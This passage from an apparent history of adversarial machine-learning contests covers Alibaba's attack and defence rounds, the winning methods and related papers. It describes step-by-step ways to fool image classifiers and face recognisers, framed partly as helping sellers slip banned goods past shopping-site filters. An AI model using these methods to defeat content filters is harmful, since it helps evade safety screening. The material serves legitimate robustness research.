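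A team that fooled the models on 80% of the images, with an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.3, would have quality terms of √0.9 (0.949) and √0.8 (0.894), and so would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.949 × 0.894 = 67.9. A team could change its images up to an LPIPS of 0.2 without losing points, but an LPIPS of 0.7 reduced the score to zero, however many images fooled the models.

The organisers added LPIPS mainly to stop teams from replacing the originals with other photographs that classifiers get wrong, which are easy to find online. That rule made sense for a contest, but a real seller can make such a substitution. If the filter blocks one photograph of a banned knife, the seller can photograph it again from another angle. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the seller is like a spammer, who only needs to get some content through, while the contest's teams had to work like a pirate, starting from a picture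 somebody else had chosen.

The quality factor in the table is a team's score divided by its success rate, which equals the product of the two quality terms. A factor of 1 means that the team lost no points for image quality.

| Team | First-stage success | First-stage quality factor | Second-stage success | Second-stage quality factor | Second-stage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 0.943 | 82.76% | 0.905 | 74.93 |
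| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 0.920 | 76.04% | 0.754 | 57.32 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 0.913 | 76.6% | 0.827 | 63.31 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 0.923 | 80.0% | 0.828 | 66.27 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 0.909 | 80.0% | 0.705 | 56.37 |

These teams took the top five places in the final, in that order. Most of them succeeded less often against the larger models of the second stage, and all five accepted worse-looking images to keep their success rates up. AdvRandom lost the least on image quality. GoodAdv raised its success rate by 30 points but lost a quarter of its possible score because of poor image quality. It was fourth of the five on the program's figures, but people placed it second.

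On the automatic score alone, it might have missed the final. yufengzhe1 lists Advers as "TOP 10" in the second stage and "TOP 4" in the final, where it came fourth. If "TOP 10" likewise means tenth, then GoodAdv, DemiguiseWoo and fangzheng00, which all scored lower, were outside the ten automatic places and reached the final only because the experts picked them.

### Five people for every picture

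In the final, people judged only the images that had fooled the target model. Five markers compared each one with its original and voted on whether it still showed the same thing. Five also graded its quality on five levels:

- The image is basically the same as the original.
- The quality is good, and a person can clearly identify the object.
- The quality is so-so.
- The quality is poor, and a person cannot recognise the object at a glance.
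- The quality is very poor, and a person can barely identify the object.

The final score was

$$S_{\mathrm{final}} = \sum_{\text{successful images}} S_s \times \frac{S_q}{5}$$

where $S_s$ is 1 if most markers thought the meaning had survived and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is the average grade. Chen and colleagues number the grades from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, but the formula makes sense only the other way round, and the winners treated 5 as the best. An image with an average grade of 3 therefore earned 0.6 points, and a perfect entry would have scored 5,000.

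The organisers' table of results uses this scale. The same paper's descriptions of the methods give 10,567.8 for GoodAdv, 9,081.6 for Advers and 9,026.2 for fangzheng00. These are five times the figures in the table because they have not been divided by 5.

Three teams published enough to work out both their success rate and their average grade. AdvRandom gave its average grade, 2.85, and Advers and fangzheng00 gave their success rates. The winners also gave the runner-up's average grade as 2.3. This could mean the second-placed team or the second-best grade, but either way GoodAdv's average was at most about 2.3, so it must have fooled the model on roughly 92% of the images or more.

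| Team | Final score | Success rate in the final | Average grade, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 2,210 | About 77.5% | 2.85 |
| GoodAdv | 2,114 | About 92% or more | About 2.3 or less |
| DemiguiseWoo | 1,861 | Not published | Not published |
| Advers | 1,816 | 95.48% | 1.90 |
| fangzheng00 | 1,805 | 78.38% | 2.30 |

GoodAdv, in second place, finished ahead of fangzheng00, in fifth, because it fooled the model far more often. Its images were no better than fangzheng00's, though Chen and colleagues attributed its second place to the good visual quality of most of its images.

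The formula balanced success against image quality. In the last two rows, Advers fooled the model on 855 more photographs than fangzheng00 but finished only 11 points ahead because its images looked worse.

The grades were also low. The winning entry averaged slightly less than "so-so", and Advers's images averaged slightly worse than the grade for objects that people cannot recognise at a glance. These averages count an image as zero if the markers thought its meaning had changed, so the images that earned points had somewhat higher grades. Even so, many of the winning images can hardly have been adversarial examples in the strict sense.

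The program gave Advers a much better quality factor than fangzheng00, but the human markers put fangzheng00 ahead. It is hard to tell whether people and the program disagreed about what looks good, because the images were new and Advers had changed its method in between. In the automatic stages, Advers had limited the overall size of the change, measured as a Euclidean distance, because that fooled the models more often. The noise sometimes gathered in odd-looking blotches, so for the human markers the team limited the change to each pixel instead. It also dropped momentum, because momentum made the noise easier to see.

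Having people judge the final round made sense because a team can tune its attack to a known formula. DemiguiseWoo built LPIPS into the quantity its program minimised, while Advers chose not to because people would decide the final ranking. But with twenty finalists, 5,000 images each, five markers per image and two questions per marker, human marking would require a million judgements if every attack succeeded. Another laboratory with other markers would also get different grades, which is the strongest practical argument for a pixel budget.

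### The smallest change that works

AdvRandom, the winning team, started from the observation that some photographs need more change than others to fool a model. Suppose one photograph fools a model after a change of 4 levels per pixel and another only after 16. An attacker with a fixed budget of 16 changes the first photograph four times as much as necessary and gets a worse grade, while one with a fixed budget of 4 fails on the second and gets nothing. The best budget for each image is the smallest one that works, but the attacker cannot test this on a hidden model.

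The team used a stand-in. It collected 16 high-performing networks and divided them into a training group and a validation group of eight each. For every photograph its program did the following:

1. It attacked the training group within a budget of 4 levels, using the momentum, input-diversity and translation-invariant methods together.
2. It showed the result to the validation group, which had played no part in the attack, and read off the probability that the group gave to the correct label.
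3. If that probability was below 1%, it stopped and kept the image.
4. Otherwise it moved to the next larger budget and attacked again. The full list was 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 levels.

The validation group has to be separate because an attack nearly always fools the networks whose gradients it uses. A program that tested its images on those same networks would stop at 4 levels almost every time, and most of the images would then fail against the hidden model. The 1% threshold adds a safety margin, since an image that leaves the correct label almost no probability is more likely to fool a different model than one that has only just fooled the validation group.

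Liu and colleagues later tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with three networks in each group, and compared it with the same attack at a single fixed budget. The attack fooled the target network on 63.9% of the images with the fixed budget and on 69.4% with the changing budget, which also altered the images less on average. When the average size of the change was equal, the attack with the changing budget succeeded up to 16.1 percentage points more often. The researchers chose the best settings for both versions by testing on the target network itself, so an outsider would do somewhat worse with either.

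They also worked out how to divide the networks without asking the target. They measured how often an attack built on each network fooled each of the others, and preferred a division in which such attacks seldom succeeded, both within a group and between the two. Networks that differ within the training group force the attack to find a change that works widely. If the groups resembled each other, the validation group would accept images too early. Liu and colleagues combined these success rates into one number, where lower is better, and tried three divisions of the same six networks:

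| Number for the division (lower is better) | Score with a fixed budget | Score with a changing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | 8.66% | 11.6% |
| 2.56 | 7.32% | 9.48% |
| 2.70 | 6.41% | 8.23% |

The score here is the success rate multiplied by an average reward for small changes. The changing budget scored highest under every division, and the choice of division affected the score about as much as the choice of method did.

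### Putting the change into fine detail

GoodAdv, the runner-up, set no limit on the change to the pixels. Its members reasoned that human eyes are not very sensitive to fine detail, so a change made of fast waves of brightness should be less visible than one made of slow waves. Their program uses the same formula as the frequency filter that came fifth among the defences in 2019. That filter multiplied each wave by a fixed 0 or 1, but GoodAdv's program finds a multiplier for each wave by following the gradient of a loss, as PGD does with pixels. The attack can strengthen or weaken waves already in the photograph, but it cannot add new ones.

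To keep the image presentable, the program also used the same multipliers for red, green and blue, and took larger steps for high-frequency waves than for low-frequency ones. Separate multipliers had visibly shifted the colours, and the larger steps put most of the change in the fine detail. The team tried increasing the step size with frequency along a straight line and along a Gaussian curve, and found that the curve gave better-looking images.

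Blurring weakens a change of this kind because it removes fine detail first, and the target models in the first two stages blurred every image. This may be why GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the five in both stages. It is unclear how the team reached about 92% in the final. Its members may have strengthened the attack, or the final's models may have been easier to fool with it.

### Pixel limits in a contest without one

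Three of the top five teams still limited how much each pixel could change. AdvRandom allowed up to 64 levels, Advers 32 and fangzheng00 16. DemiguiseWoo set no explicit limit, but its program took 45 steps of 0.36 levels and five of 0.072, so no pixel could change by more than about 16.6 levels. Only GoodAdv put no limit on the change to any pixel.

The scoring is one reason. yufengzhe1 writes that Advers considered several kinds of unrestricted attack, including generated images and patches stuck onto the photograph, but settled on small changes to every pixel because FID and LPIPS penalised images that differed greatly from the original. Human marking also favoured small changes, since the top grade went to images basically the same as the original. A photograph recoloured to show a different season would not earn that grade, even if anyone could still tell what was in it.

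At every stage, entries lost points for visible changes to the image, although the organisers had set out to study attackers who need not worry about such changes. Under a rule that followed their argument, markers would have judged only whether a person could easily see what the picture showed. Every image that passed would have received full marks, so the pirate's cropped boxing match would have scored well.

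Unrestricted attacks also transferred poorly to unfamiliar networks. Liu and colleagues tested a recolouring attack that fooled the networks it was built on with 89.7% of images, but an unfamiliar network with only 9.1%. For an attack that changed the image's style, the rates were 54.2% and 12.4%. Researchers had spent years making pixel attacks transfer, and a team with ten weeks to enter could use that work immediately.

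### An attack on style

After the contest, Liu and colleagues combined the two lines of work. Their attack passes a photograph through part of a network, which turns it into many channels of features. The average and the spread of each channel carry much of the picture's style, such as its colours and textures, while the arrangement of the features carries the content. The attack changes only the averages and spreads:

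$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = e^{\tau^{\sigma}}\left(\phi(x) - \mu\right) + e^{\tau^{\mu}}\mu$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the set of features, $\mu$ is each channel's average, and $\tau^{\sigma}$ and $\tau^{\mu}$ are the numbers the attacker chooses. A second network turns the new features back into a picture. The team let the attacker multiply or divide each average and spread by up to 3.5. Even an unrestricted attack needed a limit like this to keep the picture recognisable.

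Adding momentum, input diversity and the changing budget raised the share of images on which the attack fooled the unfamiliar network from 12.4% to 58.3%. The team then tested the attack on models that other researchers had hardened against small pixel changes. The table shows how often some of these models still gave the right label.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 4 levels | AdvRandom's pixel attack | Style attack |
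|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training | 66.9% | 35.7% | 64.7% | 28.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 with adversarial training and denoising layers | 80.3% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 47.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2, no adversarial training | 99.5% | 0.0% | 81.3% | 86.0% |

PGD apparently had full access to each model and the other two attacks had none, but the style attack was still more effective than PGD on five of the six adversarially trained models tested. This is better evidence for the organisers' argument than anything in the contest, and the result would probably be the same for the models in the white-box track.

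There are two reasons for caution. No markers checked whether the restyled pictures were still easy to read, so the claim that they kept their meaning depends on the method and the team's printed examples. Also, EfficientNet-L2, which had no special defence, withstood the style attack better than any of the hardened models. It was trained on a vast number of ordinary photographs, which may have included many unusual colours and textures.

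### Prizes, recruitment and who took part

Liu and colleagues reported 1,559 teams, but Chen and colleagues counted 3,007 submissions from only around one hundred teams. As in the white-box track, most registered teams apparently never submitted anything.

Alibaba paid prizes to the top ten teams, from $20,000 for the winner to $2,000 each for places seven to ten. The prizes total $52,000, about half of the $100,000 listed on the rules page for the round, and the rest presumably went to the white-box track. Teams could have up to eight members. Alibaba also promised a boxed medal, made for its 20th anniversary, to teams with especially creative ideas.

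| Place | Team | Institutions | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | Peking University and University of Waterloo | $20,000 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University | $10,000 |
| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | Beijing Institute of Technology and Guangzhou University | $5,000 |
| 4 | Advers | Beihang University and KAIST, in South Korea | $3,000 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | Army Engineering University of the PLA | $3,000 |

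Fangcheng Liu of the winning team is very probably the Equation who came third in Alibaba's earlier ImageNet contest, since he published his code under the GitHub name Equationliu. Huanqian Yan of Advers had co-written Beihang's entry in the 2020 object-detection contest.

GoodAdv came from Tsinghua, which helped organise the track. Two of the team's members, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, are also listed as authors of the organisers' paper, among the Alibaba and Tsinghua staff and students who are named ahead of the contestants. Chen and colleagues do not say what part the two had in running the contest, or what rules applied to entrants from Tsinghua. GoodAdv's first-stage success rate of 46%, by far the lowest of the five, suggests that the team had no advance knowledge of the target models.

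All seven members of the fifth-placed team were from a university of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Their entry was technically modest: they ran published transfer methods for 100 steps on eight public networks, four of them adversarially trained, and added random rotations of up to 30 degrees. All of this was publicly available, so they probably learned little from the contest that they could not have learned from the open literature. Chen and colleagues do not say why the university was interested in the subject. The team's placing shows that military researchers could enter Alibaba's contests on the same terms as everyone else, including the recruitment fast track for the top 20 teams.

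It is unconfirmed whether any member of the top five teams later joined Alibaba or its financial affiliate, Ant Group. The best evidence of recruitment is an internship. Qilong Zhang, a student at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, was an intern at Alibaba when he worked on *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attack on classifiers whose task and training data the attacker does not know. His co-authors at Alibaba included Yuefeng Chen, Yuan He and Hui Xue, who had all helped to organise the unrestricted track. Zhang reportedly came sixth in that track with green hand, the team that won the white-box track, but no reliable source confirms this. He may not have got the internship through the contest, because researchers at his university had been publishing on transfer attacks since at least 2020. The internship does not seem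 to have led to a permanent job at Alibaba, since his GitHub profile gives his employer as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

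## 2021 and 2022: contests on defence, and Alibaba's own robustness papers

In the two known rounds after the sixth, teams defended models instead of attacking them. The seventh, on robust logo detection, accompanied ACM Multimedia, a conference scheduled for October 2021. A later round accompanied a workshop at AAAI, a leading AI conference, in February 2022.

### Finding logos in altered pictures

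A logo detector draws a box around each brand logo in a photograph and names the brand. Shopping sites can use one to find counterfeits, so sellers of counterfeits have a reason to defeat it. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective and Robust Detector for Logo Detection*, describe the contest task and their entry, which came second. Teams had to find the logos in 50,472 altered photographs without knowing how the organisers had altered them. The alterations were easy to see but still defeated common detectors.

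Logos are hard to find even in unaltered pictures. In realistic photographs a logo covers on average less than 1% of the pixels, and a few famous brands have plenty of training examples while most brands have very few. The score was mean average precision, which combines how many of a brand's logos a detector found with how many of its boxes for that brand were right, then averages over all brands. A brand with 20 photographs therefore counted as much as one with 20,000.

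Jia and colleagues got their largest gain from a method for rare brands. In ordinary training, every picture of a famous brand pushes down the detector's score for all the other brands. A rare brand gets thousands of pushes down and only a few up, so the detector learns never to name it. The team used a published remedy, equalization loss v2, which keeps a running ratio $g$ of each brand's upward pushes to its downward ones and reweights both:

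$$q = 1 + 4\,(1 - f(g)), \qquad r = f(g), \qquad f(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-12(g - 0.8)}}$$

Here $q$ multiplies the upward pushes and $r$ the downward ones. For a rare brand with a ratio of 0.1, the upward pushes count five times as much and the downward ones almost disappear. For a brand with a ratio of 1, the multipliers are about 1.3 and 0.9, so the pushes change little.

The team reported that this improved its results by about 16.1%. A better detector design added about 8%, and training and testing on pictures at several sizes added about 3.9%. Training on pictures with added noise, rain, fog and blur, which was meant to help the detector resist attack, helped less than any of these. Jia and colleagues call such pictures adversarial examples, but made them without using any model's gradients. Their final score was 0.651 out of 1.

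They suggest that resizing also helped by breaking up the structure of the attacker's changes. Random resizing had done well as a defence in Google's 2017 contest, before attackers adopted it. In the logo round, the test pictures were made in advance, so no attacker could adapt to a team's defence.

Jia and colleagues report 36,489 teams, more than 20 times the number in the white-box track of the sixth round. Most probably registered without competing, as in earlier rounds. Logo detection may also have attracted people who knew nothing about adversarial attacks, since a team could do well with ordinary engineering. One of the runners-up, Huanqian Yan, had competed in two earlier rounds. The winner is unconfirmed.

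*Deep Learning for Logo Detection* (2022), a survey, lists this contest alongside one on few-shot logo detection, which means learning to detect a brand's logo from a handful of pictures. The few-shot contest may have been another round of Alibaba's series, but no reliable source confirms this.

### Fixed models, better data

Alibaba and Tsinghua ran the AAAI round together, and its subject was training data. The organisers explained on the workshop's page that most contests fix the data and have entrants improve the model, whereas a recent Data-Centric AI Competition had fixed the model and had entrants improve the data (AAAI, 2022). Research on defences had also concentrated on models, they wrote, and few people had asked what kind of training set would make any model more robust. No source explains why Alibaba stopped holding attack contests, but the leading attacks in the white-box track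 had finished almost level, so another contest of that kind might have taught the organisers little.

Each team submitted at most 50,000 small labelled pictures for CIFAR-10's ten classes and chose a few training settings, such as the learning rate. The organisers trained the models on this data and scored them on a secret test set.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ResNet50, DenseNet121 | WideResNet, PreActResNet18 |
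| Who took part | Everyone | The top 50 |
| What teams could change | Data and training settings | Training settings only |
| Score with the baseline data | 75.23 | 63.31 |

The second stage used new models and a new test set, so data that suited only the first pair of networks scored worse. If two teams tied, the one with fewer pictures won.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, who came eighth of 3,691 teams, describe the second-stage test set in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) as a mixture of unaltered pictures, pictures with 18 kinds of corruption such as noise, and adversarial pictures made in three ways. They trained the second-stage models on 50,000 pictures of one kind at a time to find out what each kind helped with. The table gives PreActResNet18's accuracy.

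| Training pictures | Unaltered test pictures | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | 96.4% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| One-step attack (FGSM), 8 levels | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| PGD, 8 levels | 73.0% | 44.1% | 78.6% |

Training on random noise raised accuracy on adversarial pictures from 37.2% to 64.3%. Goodfellow and his co-authors had found noise nearly useless, but against an attacker who had the model's gradients. The contest's organisers made their adversarial pictures in advance by attacking several other models together, so no submission faced an attack built against it. Changes made that way are more fragile, and a model trained on noise can withstand many of them.

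Training on the one-step pictures was worse than using no defence at all. Liu and colleagues think a single large step destroys too much of the original picture. Another possible reason is that the change follows directly from the correct label, so a model can learn to read the label from the change and then fail on pictures without it. Their best mixture had 10,000 pictures with Gaussian noise, 10,000 with salt-and-pepper noise and 30,000 made with PGD. A learning rate that repeatedly fell and jumped back up added two to three points.

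*Exploiting the Potential of Datasets* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that came third in the first stage, with 98.96, and fourth in the second, with 85.19. The team trained on no unaltered pictures. One-fifth of their data was adversarial, and the rest had one of 14 corruptions. To make the adversarial pictures, they attacked five networks at once for 300 steps, with momentum, input diversity and the translation-invariant method. Attackers in the earlier rounds had used the same methods to fool hidden models.

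With this data, ResNet50's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 60.5% on adversarial pictures and from 55.1% to 83.4% on corrupted ones, but fell from 98.6% to 92.8% on unaltered ones. In the same researchers' tests, MobileNetV2, a small network, gained only 3.7 points on adversarial pictures and 15.9 on corrupted ones, although Zhong and colleagues claim gains of more than 20 points on both.

A more serious problem is that the team chose its 50,000 pictures at random from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including the official test pictures, which the organisers had advised against using. According to Liu and colleagues, the organisers made the second-stage test set from those test pictures. About five in six of the pictures used to make that set would therefore have been in the training data in some altered form, which probably raised the team's score.

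The test also contained more corrupted pictures than adversarial ones. Zhong and colleagues say that 4.55% of the pictures in the second-stage test, or one in 22, were unaltered. That fits a test made up of one unaltered set, 18 corrupted sets and three adversarial sets, all of equal size. If the organisers counted every picture equally, as their page implies, the adversarial pictures determined only about 14% of the score. Both teams instead gave the three kinds of picture equal weight in their published results.

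Adding adversarial pictures to a training set in advance takes less computing than adversarial training, which makes new ones throughout. But because the pictures do not change as the model learns, they offer little protection against someone who can attack the finished model directly. Some researchers still use the approach against attackers without that access, as Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did in *Data-Centric Robust Training for Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* to save computing.

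The AAAI round is the last in the series for which there is reliable evidence, but there may have been later rounds, and Alibaba seems never to have announced an end. Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence later helped run a separate contest with the company RealAI, with tracks on deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)*.

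### Attacks in a chain

Alibaba's organisers also published research. Xiaofeng Mao and Yuefeng Chen, who helped run the unrestricted track, wrote several of the papers with Hui Xue and others. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), they tried to automate the choice of attack, which researchers usually make by hand.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks separately, whereas Mao and colleagues ran attacks one after another, each starting from the image the last had produced. An early attack can bring the image close to being misclassified, and a later one can then cause the error. In one example, rotating or shifting the picture and then applying FGSM gave an error rate 26% higher than using the two attacks separately and keeping whichever worked.

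The difficulty is choosing the chain. For attacks with a pixel budget, each link could be any of six attacks or no attack, at one of eight strengths and with one of eight numbers of steps. This gives 448 options per link and about 90 million chains of three links. The team searched them with a genetic algorithm:

1. The program creates a set of random chains.
2. It runs each chain on sample images. After every link it trims the total change back to the budget, so that a long chain cannot cheat.
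3. It scores each chain by the number of images that fool the model, minus a charge for every gradient step.
4. It keeps the better chains, combines parts of them, makes random alterations and repeats the process.

The search took three days on one graphics processor, using one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It found a chain of three attacks, in which the first two aim at several wrong labels in turn and the third is based on the gap between the model's scores. The team then used the chain unchanged on other models. The table gives accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

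| Defended model | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 51.27% | 49.25% | 49.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.25% | 51.28% | 51.19% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 49.88% | 41.44% | 40.87% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 42.87% | 40.03% | 38.30% |

On the CIFAR-10 models, the chain needed 800 gradient calculations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack, so the main benefit was speed. The gain in strength was mostly about 0.1 points, similar to the margin by which the white-box track's winners later beat AutoAttack with a different method. The gain looks larger on ImageNet, but it amounts to about 17 of the 1,000 images tested. The comparison seems fair, because the team measured 59.53% for the Carmon2019 model under AutoAttack, the same figure that RobustBench gives.

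The chain made much more difference when the team removed the pixel budget. They tested two leading defences from an earlier contest, in which a classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. Both defences got nearly every picture right against each attack alone, but a chain that added fog twice and then a small pixel change cut their accuracy to around zero. The defences had evidently learned to resist only particular attacks. When Alibaba opened registration for the unrestricted track the following month, its organisers already had evidence that such attacks were a problem.

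The composite attack did not become the usual test. Even the 2023 ARES benchmark, which three of the attack's inventors helped create, used AutoAttack instead.

### Training on a visual vocabulary

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier worse on ordinary pictures, but it does not seem to harm language models in this way and can even improve them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, thought this was because text consists of separate symbols. An attack on text can produce a misspelling that people really make, but no camera produces the faint pattern of pixel changes that an attack adds to a photograph. The researchers therefore turned pictures into something like text before attacking them.

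They used VQGAN, a network that rebuilds pictures from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. It converts a picture into a grid of number lists, replaces each list with the nearest entry in the vocabulary, and turns the result back into a picture. Written as $Q$, this process goes inside the usual formula for adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L(Q(x+\delta), y, \theta)\right]$$

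There is no limit on $\delta$ because the vocabulary keeps the result looking like a picture. For each training image the program does the following:

1. It rebuilds the image with VQGAN and gives the result to the classifier.
2. It computes how each pixel of the rebuilt image would have to change to raise the classifier's error.
3. It adds a small change in that direction to the original image.
4. It rebuilds the altered image with VQGAN. The change makes some parts of the grid switch to a different entry in the vocabulary, so the picture changes in a more natural way than the raw pixels did.
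5. It trains the classifier on this picture with the correct label.

In the third step, the team used the gradient for the rebuilt image as if it were the gradient for the original, since the two images are nearly the same. Computing the exact gradient would have meant passing back through VQGAN, which would have more than tripled the memory and computing needed.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Error on corrupted pictures (lower is better) |
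|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.13% | 12.19% | 76.70 |
| With discrete adversarial training | 76.52% | 30.66% | 74.16 |
| ViT-Huge, pre-trained with the MAE method | 86.90% | 60.16% | 33.92 |
| With discrete adversarial training | 87.02% | 63.77% | 31.40 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly in both cases, whereas standard adversarial training lowers it. But the protection is much weaker than adversarial training gives, because FGSM is the easiest white-box attack to resist and the protected ResNet50 still failed against it more than two-thirds of the time. For most filters on a shopping site, this may be the better trade. The 31.40 on corrupted pictures was a record in 2022, though larger models have very probably passed it since.

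### The parts of a Transformer

Mao and several of the same colleagues had earlier studied how a network's design affects its robustness. For *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021), they took a small Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and compares them, and replaced one part at a time. They then measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and under the FGSM attack.

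| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| No information about where each patch belongs | 68.3% | 15.8% |
| Each patch compared only with its neighbours | 69.1% | 21.0% |
| Average of all patches used for the final decision | 72.4% | 28.4% |
| Neighbouring patches mixed after each comparison | 73.9% | 31.9% |

The last two changes raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 10 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Designers who looked only at ordinary accuracy could easily have missed this gain, or made accuracy under attack worse. PVT-Small, a published variant with high ordinary accuracy, scored 26.6% under FGSM, 14.1 points less than the comparable standard model. The team combined the helpful parts into a new network, which led three public rankings in 2021, for corrupted, sketched and artistic pictures. FGSM is a weak attack, so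 these figures are better for comparing designs than for judging whether any of them is safe.

AdvDrop (2021), another paper from the same circle, described an attack that removes information from a picture, whereas the usual attack adds a pattern to it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) combined the two approaches, removing traces of the correct class and adding traces of a wrong one.

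### Links between the contests and the research

The clearest link between the contests and the papers is the people involved. Chen, Mao, He and Xue organised contests and wrote papers, and Hang Su of Tsinghua, whom Pang lists among his collaborators, co-wrote the composite-attack paper.

Contestants used data from Alibaba. Jia and colleagues trained their logo detector on Open Brands, a collection of 584,920 pictures with about 1.3 million marked logos, which Rong Zhang, He and Xue of Alibaba had published with two co-authors in 2020, before the logo round. There is no sign that Alibaba used data from the contestants. The three papers by Mao and his colleagues relied on public collections such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

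The papers also did not take their attacks or themes from contest entries. The composite attack drew on published methods, and the team finished it before the white-box track began. In 2021 Mao and colleagues were testing networks against attacks and ordinary corruption together, some months before the AAAI round did the same. The organisers seem to have built contests around questions they were already studying. The contests may still have taught them things they never published, since winners of the sixth round had to hand over their code.

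Alibaba collected much of this work in *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a free software library for training and testing robust image models. By September 2022 Alibaba had added 13 worked examples of robust training and five tools for analysing the results. The library also included the code for discrete adversarial training. The Tsinghua group kept a version inside its own ARES software, according to the instructions in thu-ml's *EasyRobust*. The last change to Alibaba's version was in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

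## How other Chinese technology companies worked on robustness before 2023

In 2018, a year before Alibaba's IJCAI challenge, the security company KEEN added an adversarial-attack contest to GeekPwn, the hacking contest it had founded in 2014. Tencent, Alibaba and the online retailer JD.com were represented in the new contest's live rounds, and an intern from Baidu gave a demonstration there.

### GeekPwn's contest of 2018

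KEEN called the new event the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. According to a TechNode (2018) article sponsored by GeekPwn, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had run Google's contest the year before, directed it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The tracks were again non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence. GeekPwn (2018) announced that nearly a hundred teams competed online for $100,000 in prizes.

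Attackers could change each pixel by up to 32 levels out of 255, twice the 2017 maximum. They had one second per image instead of five, though on a faster graphics processor. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe how they won both attack tracks. They first tried TSAIL's winning momentum attack from 2017, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, but it came only seventh in the development round. For the non-targeted track they switched to a network that another 2017 team had trained to turn any photograph into an adversarial example. It needs no gradients when it runs, so the time limit hardly mattered. The network had been trained for changes of up to 16 levels, and they doubled every change it made. In their tests on 1,000 photographs, the modified network fooled TSAIL's 2017 denoiser every time, while the shortened momentum attack succeeded 69.9% of the time.

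The organisers also changed how they scored defences. Google had averaged over all the attacks, but GeekPwn counted an image as correct only if the defence labelled it correctly under all 48 attacks. The winning entry, described in Xie, Wu and colleagues' *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), scored 50.6%. TSAIL came second with 40.8%, and every other entry scored below 10%. Xie's team also tested the 2017 denoiser under this rule, against five of that year's best attacks with changes of 32 levels, and it scored 0.04%. Liao and colleagues had trained the denoiser only on changes of 16 levels, but Xie's team had trained its own networks at 16 too.

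Xie's networks clean their own intermediate features, not the picture. For each position $i$ in a grid of features, a denoising block computes

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the feature at position $j$, $f$ gives more weight to features that resemble the one at $i$, and $C$ keeps the weights in proportion. Averaging over the whole picture suppresses noise. The block then adds the result to the original features, so that the network does not lose useful detail.

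These blocks were new, but most of the network's robustness came from adversarial training. Against the five 2017 attacks, the network scored 43.1% without the blocks and 49.5% with a block at every stage. Training used 30 steps of PGD for each update, whereas practical training on ImageNet in 2017 had used a one-step attack. It took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, which few university groups could have afforded. Xie did the work as an intern at Facebook while he was a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University.

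GeekPwn also held live rounds. TSAIL beat five other teams to win the first, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August, according to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018). Xie and Yuxin Wu of Facebook won the second, in Shanghai in October, where they made Amazon's celebrity recogniser identify the host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. TSAIL came third. USTC-ALIBABA, apparently a joint entry by Alibaba and the University of Science and Technology of China, was one of the teams that received a special mention. Researchers from that university seem to have won the defence track of Alibaba's own contest the following year.

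### An intern's attack on Tencent's face service

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, let a student intern attack one of its own products. Yinpeng Dong of TSAIL did most of the work for *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) while he was an intern at Tencent AI Lab. The attack assumes that the face recogniser gives only a yes or no answer on whether two photographs show the same person, whereas competitors in the 2018 Moscow contest could see the whole embedding.

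With only yes or no to go on, an attacker who starts from their own photograph and adds noise will almost never see the answer change. Dong and colleagues started from the other end. Their program begins with the target person's photograph, which the system accepts, and gradually turns it into the attacker's:

1. It draws a small random change on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 cells. It keeps one value in 20, favouring places where earlier changes succeeded, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.
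2. It adds a slight pull towards the attacker's own photograph.
3. It submits the result. If the system still accepts the picture and the picture is closer to the attacker's, the program keeps the change, and otherwise discards it.
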